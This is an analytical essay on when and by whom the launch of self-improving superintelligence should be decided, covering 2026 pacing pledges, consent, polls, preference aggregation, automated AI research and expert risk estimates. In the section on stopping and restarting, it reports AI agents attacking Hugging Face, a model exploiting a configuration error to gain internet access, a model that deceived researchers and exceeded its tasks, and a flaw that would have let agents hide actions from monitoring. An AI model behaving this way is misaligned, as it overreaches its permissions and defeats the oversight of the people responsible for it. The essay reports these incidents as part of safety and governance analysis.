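In 2026, developers openly made their restraint depend on their rivals. In February, Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy, which sets out when the company will hold back. It dropped a promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would not pause without a significant lead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The leading team in *Racing to the Precipice* follows much the same rule when capabilities are public, taking more care the further ahead it is. If all the leading companies adopted Anthropic's rule while only a few months apart, none would pause.

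In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI research. It did not call for a pause. It argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to slow down together do not yet exist. The signatories did not all hold the same view of pacing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that one signatory from Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to reacting in a panic.

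Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed in September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries then coordinate, and that governments finally seek a worldwide agreement that includes authoritarian states. The evaluators would address the problem of hidden capabilities that Fudenberg and Koh describe. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that neither had endorsed the whole plan.

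An agreement to slow down might also be illegal. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that American courts could treat it as a deal between competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Companies that would all prefer a slower race may therefore need a government's permission to slow down. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* doubts that they would do so even with permission. It says that biologists restrained their own work on DNA in 1975 but that commercial rivals seldom do the same, and it gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

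On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and outside audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so in his model each lab gains as much from hurrying as before. Audits might still lead labs to spend more on safety, but in the model that helps much less than slowing down. Even if every lab had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%.

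Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, which he called "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company also waits 14 days before letting any new model that advances the frontier work on its successors, except on safety. Amodei asked Congress to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 gives some idea of how much more restraint a company would accept if its rivals had to do the same. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objected that the plan relies on officials whom nobody has made trustworthy, and that such rules would protect the companies already ahead.

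Amodei's other hope is that rivals will copy good behaviour. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices drew them to Anthropic, and he reports that those companies soon take an interest in the same practices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this usually does some good, but he objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and that rivals copy that too.

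There is little evidence so far that one company's restraint slows the others. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after the appeal in September. Those releases came before Anthropic announced its delay, so they don't show how Google will respond to it.

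## The view that those put at risk must decide

Even if every developer in the world agreed on a launch date, almost everyone whose life was at stake would have had no part in the decision. Some people think this matters more than whether the date was a good one. On this view, the expected value of a launch is relevant only if the developer has the right to risk other people's lives.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares a launch to risky surgery rather than to Russian roulette. The patient has severe heart disease and will probably die soon without the operation. But a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds, and a launch would be like operating on eight billion people at once.

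### Imposing a risk on someone else

Expected utility adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has objected to this way of judging risks since the early 2000s. He presumes that people have a right not to be endangered by others. An absolute right would forbid driving, so he allows an exception for risks that are part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the people exposed. Drivers endanger each other, but they all get the same freedom to drive.

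A launch does not fit this exception well. Hardly anyone could impose a similar risk on the developer in return, and the developer's shareholders would probably gain more than most people. But if the AI cured everyone's diseases, everyone might still benefit overall. On Hansson's view, a developer that had committed to sharing the benefits would have a better case for launching than one that had not, even if the chance of disaster were the same.

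Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, think an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. They disagree about how to treat risks. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome and discount a possible harm by its probability. Ex post contractualists consider the person who ends up harmed and count the harm in full.

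Suppose a vaccine spares a million children a week of fever but will kill about one of them. Ex ante, each child avoids a week of fever but takes on a one-in-a-million chance of death, which most parents would accept. Ex post, a child dies so that others can avoid a fever. Contractualists usually compare complaints one at a time, and no single fever is as bad as a death, so the ex post view forbids the vaccine. It also seems to forbid many ordinary activities, such as air travel.

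The ex post view gives no clear verdict against launching. A common reason for refusing to discount a harm is that somebody is certain to suffer it, even if nobody knows who. But a launch is not certain to kill anyone, because a disaster would kill everyone and a success would kill nobody. During a delay, many people are certain to die, although nobody knows whether a launch would have saved them.

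People might also accept a risk for themselves that they would not accept for humanity. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that this is because a population can recover from individual deaths by having children. If eight billion people each took an independent 1% risk of dying, about 80 million would die. A 1% chance of extinction has the same expected number of deaths, but nobody would survive an extinction to have children. When a few people choose for everyone, humanity may take risks that its average member would refuse.

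### Consensus and consent

In October 2025 hundreds of public figures, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a Statement on Superintelligence. The statement, printed in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The institute, a think tank that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, complained that companies were going ahead without broad public consent.

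The Statement's conditions differ from a risk threshold. A developer who will launch at any chance of disaster below 2% can apply that rule alone, using its own estimate, and can launch at 1% even if everyone else objects. Under the Statement, a 1% risk is too high if the public refuses it, and public enthusiasm is not enough if scientists are divided. Better safety research automatically brings a developer closer to its own threshold, but it can meet the Statement's conditions only if it also convinces scientists and the public.

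Developers do not always state a risk threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance because the company had not said explicitly how much risk it would accept.

The Statement does not define "broad" or "strong", so people could argue for years about whether a launch had met its conditions. Scientific consensus looks a long way off. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

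A second statement, "MisAnthropic", appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published it. The statement accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company warns could escape human control, and of trying to "amass power in the name of the greater good". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 signatories and reported no immediate response from Anthropic. The company's chief executive had called for a coordinated slowdown two months earlier.

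The Future of Life Institute's two leaders signed, and the same day the institute published its own post, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). In the post, Anthony Aguirre, one of the two leaders, urged Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improvement immediately and to press for laws that would make its competitors stop too. The post quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The 2025 Statement made public consent a condition, but the post does not. According to Mint, the campaign had the support of people who want faster AI progress as well as people who want it slower. They could agree that a company should not make this decision for everyone, even though they disagreed about what the decision should be.

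### What people tell pollsters

Most polls suggest that the public would accept less risk than developers are taking. In a Politico survey of 2,064 American adults in September 2026, 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI and 31% wanted to continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). In the same survey, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37% would take risks to keep the country's lead, according to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency. Another poll from that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

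*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries chose between packages of rules. They generally preferred safety to innovation, and public regulation to self-regulation by companies.

About 64% of Americans said nobody should build superintelligence until it is proven safe or controllable, according to a Future of Life Institute survey cited in Futurism's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon*. The figure deserves some caution because the institute campaigns for a ban. It is also unclear how much risk respondents would accept. Read literally, their answer allows almost none, but people also call cars safe despite the risk of crashes.

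People's answers to polls about AI risk may not be settled judgements. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Pollsters have mostly asked about the pace of development and how worried people are. They do not seem to have asked what chance of extinction people would accept in return for, say, a cure for ageing, which is the figure a developer would need.

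### The old and the young

People would have reason to answer that question differently even if they agreed about all the facts. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. The old and the sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later launch, and the poor have less to lose and more to gain.

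The launch model shows roughly how large the conflict is. Suppose again that the disaster chance is 50% now and falls by a tenth of its remaining value each year, and that a successful launch gives everyone 1,400 more years. Someone who expects to live another 10 years, with a constant yearly risk of death, should want to launch after about four months, when the disaster chance is 48%. Someone who expects another 60 years should want to wait nearly 13 years, until it is 13%.

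Real young people have even more reason to wait, because their risk of death starts very low. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in a year, the rate Bostrom assumes for everyone after a successful launch. If living longer is all that counts, such a person loses nothing by waiting until ageing raises that risk.

The risk a person should accept also depends on quality of life. Suppose a launch would extend someone's remaining life only from 40 years to 60. If they value each year in proportion to its quality, they should accept a disaster chance of up to 33% if their life would be no better afterwards, and up to 67% if it would be twice as good.

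A vote would settle the launch date, but people's interests would still conflict. Suppose three people expected to live another 10, 40 and 60 years, and each voted for whichever date was closer to the one best for them. A majority would support the middle person's date, 9.4 years away. The person expected to live another 10 years would have a 61% chance of dying before then.

Giving priority to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, would bring the launch forward, since old and sick people are badly off in how much life they have left. It would instead delay the launch if a life is full at about seventy and further years add little, because the young would then have the most to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom rejects the idea that later years add little, and cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most a month of a remaining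 year for excellent health.

Actual opinions may not divide by age in this way. Bostrom gives several reasons why people's stated preferences might not match their narrow interests. Age groups may hold different beliefs about the danger, for example, and a grandmother may care more about her grandchildren's chances than her own.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Suppose a parliament has to combine all these interests. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a planner in this position has surprisingly little freedom. Assume that everyone, including the planner, meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and agrees about the probabilities. Assume also that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. The planner must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

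W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here uᵢ is the utility of person i, and wᵢ is the weight the planner gives that utility. The theorem does not fix the weights, so parliament must still decide how much an 80-year-old's gain counts against a 20-year-old's loss.

The theorem also relies on shared beliefs, which people do not have about a launch. When beliefs differ, even unanimity can be misleading. For example, two people may both want to fight a duel because each is sure of winning. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity.

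A launch can produce it too. In this example, waiting is worth 0, and both people measure gains and losses on the same scale.

| | A | B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster chance | 1% | 60% | 30.5% |
| Gain from success | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Loss from disaster | 50 | 1 | 25.5 |
| Expected value of launching | +0.5 | +3.4 | −4.0 |

A and B both favour launching, each for a reason the other rejects, but a planner who averages their beliefs and their values refuses. A thinks disaster would be terrible but very unlikely, and would oppose launching if its chance were above about 2%. B thinks disaster is likely but would hardly mind it, and would still launch if its chance were as high as about 91%.

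Mongin showed in the 1990s that this problem is general. If people differ enough in both beliefs and values, a planner who meets Savage's conditions cannot always follow their unanimous preferences without adopting one person's views entirely. In 2004 the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed requiring the planner to follow unanimous preferences only when people agree about the relevant probabilities. They showed that the planner must then use a weighted average of people's probabilities and a weighted sum of their utilities, as in the last column of the table.

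That column still depends on the weights. The planner refuses only if the combined chance of disaster is above about 18%. Giving A's beliefs three-quarters of the weight would lower that chance to about 16% and reverse the decision. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, another common way of combining beliefs, would lower it to 11% and also reverse the decision.

Unanimous opposition to a launch can be spurious too. With the signs in the table reversed, both people oppose a launch that the averaging planner would accept. A large majority for or against a launch is therefore weak evidence of people's values unless they roughly agree on the danger. This is a good reason for the Statement to require scientific consensus as well as public support, provided the public comes to share the scientists' view.

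### Deaths nobody agreed to

People who favour an early launch can also appeal to consent, because nobody has asked the people who will die during a delay whether they agree to wait. One answer is that a developer who holds back does not kill them, whereas a developer whose AI wipes out humanity kills everyone. This is a reasonable defence for a company that decides not to launch its own system. It works less well for a worldwide ban, because a government that enforces one stops other people from attempting a cure, and so owes the dying a justification too.

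Universal consent is also impossible in practice. If one person in a million objected to a launch, about 8,000 people would oppose it, and at least as many would probably oppose a ban. If everyone could veto either option, neither a launch nor a ban would be permissible.

The Statement requires strong support instead of unanimity, which avoids the deadlock but lets a majority risk everyone else's lives. Children and future generations have no vote, and Americans cannot consent on behalf of Indians or Nigerians. Democracies usually justify overruling a minority partly by saying that it can campaign to change the law later, but people who lose a vote on a launch may not get that chance.

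Decision theory can still help whoever has the authority to decide, though it cannot give a parliament that authority. It can be used to work out what each launch date would mean for people of different ages and, in the example of A and B, to identify what to investigate before a vote. B's answer would change only if the chance of disaster turned out to be above 91%, while A's depends on whether it is above or below 2%.

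## Whether there is a single, irreversible launch

A parliament can vote on a launch only if there is a particular act to vote on. The launch table and the launch model both assume such an act, which a developer takes at one moment and nobody can undo. In 2026, AI companies instead handed their research over to AI a little at a time, and several times they stopped and started again.

### How much AI research AI does

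Most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with the newest model as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

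Deciding what to try next is harder to hand over to AI than writing code. To test how well its models do it, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed the models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared their answers with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

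In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research is automated. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, describes the scale, which comes from the research group Epoch AI. It runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At level 4, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February, and none was at level 5. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

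OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were working 3.1 days for every day worked by its research staff. But over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

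Outsiders have checked only part of this. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at estimating such gains. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). That is well below the fourfold gain staff reported in their own output, as one would expect if computing power and human review also limit progress.

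### Whether the process sustains itself

A twofold speed-up could be a single gain or the start of an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out a condition for telling them apart. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI is enough to keep progress speeding up without more researchers or computing power. This happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

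return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

One rough estimate uses a capability index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. On this estimate, making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points, and 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms another 1% more efficient. A self-improvement loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research about 15% more productive, because 0.065 points then produce about 1% more research, enough to repeat the original gain.

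The best available estimate is that each point of model improvement raises research productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues get this figure by spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points the company's models had improved since February 2025. At 9%, each round of improvement produces about 0.6 times the gain of the one before, so an initial 1% improvement eventually adds up to about 2.4%. To reach the threshold, where each round's gain equals the one before, the same 16 points would have had to make research about nine times as productive.

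That leaves a fair margin, but the estimate is shaky. It relies on the self-reported gain that METR distrusts, and the threshold would double to about 30% if the return to research were half as large as assumed. Cunningham and colleagues also think the 9% is rising. Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might fall back later for lack of computing power or data. A self-sustaining acceleration could also begin while people still do some of the work, and it need not coincide with a decision to launch.

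### Stopping and starting again in 2026

In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its post "Path to Astra". Anthropic reported in a 31 August post that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

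OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Meanwhile, it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks in internal tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months later by Bloomberg's count.

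Anthropic has delayed training its next model, though not in response to an incident. It reassigned more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It will extend the delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its safety work by then. But Amodei considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

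In each case, then, the developer could stop and later resume. But stopping one model did not necessarily slow research as a whole. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models in August, their computing power in the training it analysed fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

Stopping also did not undo what had already happened. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and the attack on Hugging Face came from systems that were still under evaluation. A developer can therefore cause harm before what it considers the launch.

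These cases are also weak evidence of how reversible later choices will be, because people could stop the systems only after noticing the problem and while they still controlled the computers. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this by late October. A more capable system might find such a flaw before people do, or copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control.

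### The value of keeping an option open

Arrow and Fisher's 1974 argument that reversible acts have extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, was about building on wild land. Nobody can restore a wilderness once it is destroyed, but an owner who leaves it alone can build later, after learning more about what the land is worth. In the same year, the economist Claude Henry showed that planners choose the irreversible act too often if they replace each uncertain quantity with its average, as though they would never learn more.

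The same analysis can apply to a launch. Suppose a successful launch now scores 100, a disaster 0 and never launching 60, and the chance of disaster is 30%. If the developer can only launch now or never, launching has the higher expected score, 70 against 60. Now suppose the developer can also wait for research that will show whether the system is friendly, but the delay reduces the value of a successful launch to 90.

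| Plan | System friendly (70%) | System unfriendly (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Never launch | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait, then launch regardless | 90 | 0 | 63 |
| Wait, then launch only if friendly | 90 | 60 | 81 |

Waiting for the answer is now 11 points better than launching. The information is worth 18 points, the difference between the last two rows. If the developer could only launch or never launch, it would launch at any disaster chance below 40%. If it can also wait, it should launch at once only when the chance is below about 14%.

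Waiting is worthwhile only if the information is likely enough to come. In the example, launching now is better if the research has less than about a 39% chance of settling the question, or if a rival has more than about a 14% chance of causing a disaster during the wait.

The argument is also much weaker for someone who counts only the years lived by people now alive. The earlier figures were 1,400 years per person after a successful launch now, 1,100 after a successful launch in ten years, and 40 without a launch. With a 50% chance of disaster, launching now gives an expected 700 years per person. Waiting to find out whether the system is friendly gives only 570, and is better only if the chance of disaster is above about 88%. On this view, never launching is almost as bad as disaster, so a warning not to launch is worth little. Waiting is worth much more if the ten years can also be used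 to make an unfriendly system safe.

Researchers may also learn little from a complete halt if they can learn about powerful systems only by building slightly more powerful ones. In that case, the same reasoning favours the smallest reversible step that would teach them something.

### A launch that nobody chose

A series of small steps might still end in a launch that nobody would have chosen at the start. At first this looks impossible for a single careful developer. If V₀ is the value of the starting position and Vₙ the value after n steps, then

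Vₙ − V₀ = (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁)

If the steps add up to a loss, at least one of them must have been a loss. A developer who valued every step correctly, including its effect on later choices, would have refused that step.

A developer may be unable to measure what it loses with each step. Suppose that each step brings a visible gain of 1 point and lowers the chance that people could still stop the process by 2 percentage points. If losing that ability altogether would be as bad as losing 100 points, each step gains 1 point and loses 2. But a developer that can't detect a change of less than 5 percentage points sees only the gain. After 20 steps, it has gained 20 points and lost 40, and the chance that anyone could stop the process has fallen from 100% to 60%. It would have noticed the loss at the third step if it had compared each position with the start instead of with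 the previous step.

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a similar trap in 1990. A person wears a device that passes an electric current through the body, with a thousand settings above zero. Each week the person can turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but can never turn it down. Nobody can feel the difference between adjacent settings, so each increase seems worth the money. The person ends up rich but in agony, and would gladly give back all the money to return to zero. Quinn's solution was to choose a sensible stopping point in advance and keep to it.

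AI companies have thresholds too, but they don't always stop after crossing one. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language report. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters. The threshold for a self-sustaining loop would be even harder to use as a stopping point, because the 9% estimate averages more than a year of progress, and a company could pass 15% before the average showed it.

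There are already signs that it is becoming harder for companies to return to human research, because people may lose the skills it requires. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months, and an OpenAI team stopped holding sessions to help researchers with their experiments because attendance had fallen. Anthropic also warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors. A pause after several generations would not remove an inherited flaw, and developers might have to go back to an older model and start again. Anthropic waits 14 days before a new model can help build its successors, which gives people time to look for such flaws but may not be long enough to find them.

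### Which views need a single launch

If a developer can stop and restart a self-improving AI, calculating a single launch date is much less useful, because the developer must repeatedly decide whether to take the next step. It can still use the launch model to compare the danger that another year's work removes with the danger of waiting. But it has to make that comparison for each step, and include the chance that the step will make later ones harder to undo.

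Decision rules that don't use probabilities still apply, but some of the conclusions drawn from them no longer hold. Launching was the better choice under minimax regret when the only alternative was never launching, but that result is of little use to a developer who has other choices.

The argument from the size of the future still applies, since losing the whole future over twenty steps is just as bad as losing it in one. OpenAI resumed training within weeks of pausing, so the fear that a short pause would become permanent looks weaker. OpenAI's pauses were far too brief to show whether investors would return after a long one.

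Small steps also help people who can't list all the outcomes in advance, because they can discover some of those outcomes along the way, as Savage's proverb about crossing bridges when you come to them suggests. This works only until they reach a step they can't undo, and they may not recognise that step.

If self-improvement happens in many small steps instead of a single launch, competition between developers matters at least as much. Rivals have more chances to see and respond to each other's restraint, but also more occasions to take a small step for fear that another will. The claim that the people at risk must decide still has moral force, but it is harder to act on because there may never be an obvious time to vote. A parliament could instead set rules for particular steps, such as how long developers must wait before using a new model to work on its successor.

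## Whether the chance of disaster can be known before launch

A developer that moves towards self-improving AI in small steps still has to judge how dangerous each step is. The quickest way to get a numerical estimate of the danger is to ask people who study AI.

### Asking the experts

AI Impacts, a research group, has run a large survey of AI researchers in four separate years. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. According to a Czech news report, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 people estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, giving a median of 10% and a mean of 18%.

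In the 2023 round of its survey, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 researchers. These figures don't measure extinction alone, since a future in which people survive without any control over it would also count.

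About a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for the latest round replied. As with the election poll described earlier, nobody can work out the median for the whole group without assuming something about those who didn't reply. People who choose to take part may also have unusual views. For example, the audience at a public Harvard event on AI risk, asked a similar question beforehand, gave a mean answer of 50.5%.

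The wording of a question can matter even more. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, respondents who answered in percentages gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would be extinct by 2100. When respondents answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists selection and framing effects among the well-documented biases of expert surveys.

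The Forecasting Research Institute has also compared different kinds of forecaster. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the 2022 tournament, for which it recruited experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in spring 2023 that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey that asked the institute's regular expert panel about a less extreme disaster.

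| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% |
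| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

Like Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, other people from leading AI companies give high figures. Smartmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts it at about 50%.

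Discussion has hardly narrowed the gap. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups still disagreed after four months of debate. In the 2023 project, the worried group and the sceptics looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between them. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity and the worried group giving 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm might come.

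The gap between the sceptics' and the worried group's estimates is large enough to change a launch date. In the launch model for the impersonal view, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year and a disaster chance that falls by a tenth each year, a developer who believed the sceptics would launch at once, while one who believed the worried group would wait about 29 years. But the disagreement makes no difference to someone who cares only about people now alive and must launch now or never, because every estimate in the table is far below the 97% chance of disaster at which never launching becomes the better choice.

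A developer needs to know the chance of disaster if it launches a particular system on a particular day. These estimates don't quite give that, because the forecasters were considering the whole future of AI, including later safety work and the possibility that nobody builds a self-improving system.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raises a broader objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She argues that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and that those that aren't resemble religious arguments. If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be alive to check it. Researchers can check forecasts of earlier events, but the 2023 project suggests that the results would change few minds about extinction.

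### Adding up the parts

Breaking an estimate into parts would at least show where people disagree. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, did this with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how smaller failures combine into a large one. Their tree ends in a catastrophe caused by an AI that has improved itself until it can overpower humanity. Six conditions must all hold:

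- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People build an AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in the tree because they thought many were too uncertain. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding, given that the ones above it hold, the chance of catastrophe is 1.6%. At 80% it is 26%, and at 90% it is 53%. A developer about to launch a self-improving AI can treat the first two conditions as met, which raises the lowest of these results to 6% and the highest to 66%. Modest disagreements about each condition therefore produce a large disagreement about the chance of catastrophe.

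Parts of the tree's structure are uncertain too. Developers can build some safety measures into an AI before launch and take others while it improves itself. Barrett and Baum did not know whether one kind would be enough or both would have to work, so they labelled the junction "AND/OR?". If each kind has an independent 30% chance of failing, the attempt to make the AI safe has a 9% chance of failing if either kind is enough, and 51% if both are needed. Better estimates of the two failure probabilities would not settle which result applies.

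The tree also has boxes for "other" kinds of failure, besides mistaken theories, coding errors and sabotage. These boxes bring back the problem of unawareness, since filling them in means assigning a probability to failures that nobody has described.

### Trinity and the shuttle

Physicists have tried several times to rule out the destruction of the world. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen and ignite the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this could not happen, and in July 1945 the first bomb exploded at the Trinity site in New Mexico. The best-known written analysis, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated August 1946, a year after the test.

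Konopinski and his colleagues compared the energy that nitrogen reactions would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. They made pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen nuclei react and still found that the losses exceeded the gains, so the reaction would die out. They gave no probability of disaster, and they recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a "satisfactory experimental foundation".

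The figure of "three in a million" comes from Pearl Buck, a novelist who published an interview in 1959 with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. The 1946 report contains no such calculation, and Bethe later denied that there had ever been any chance of igniting the air. Three in a million was at most a limit on acceptable risk, but people have repeated it as the physicists' estimate.

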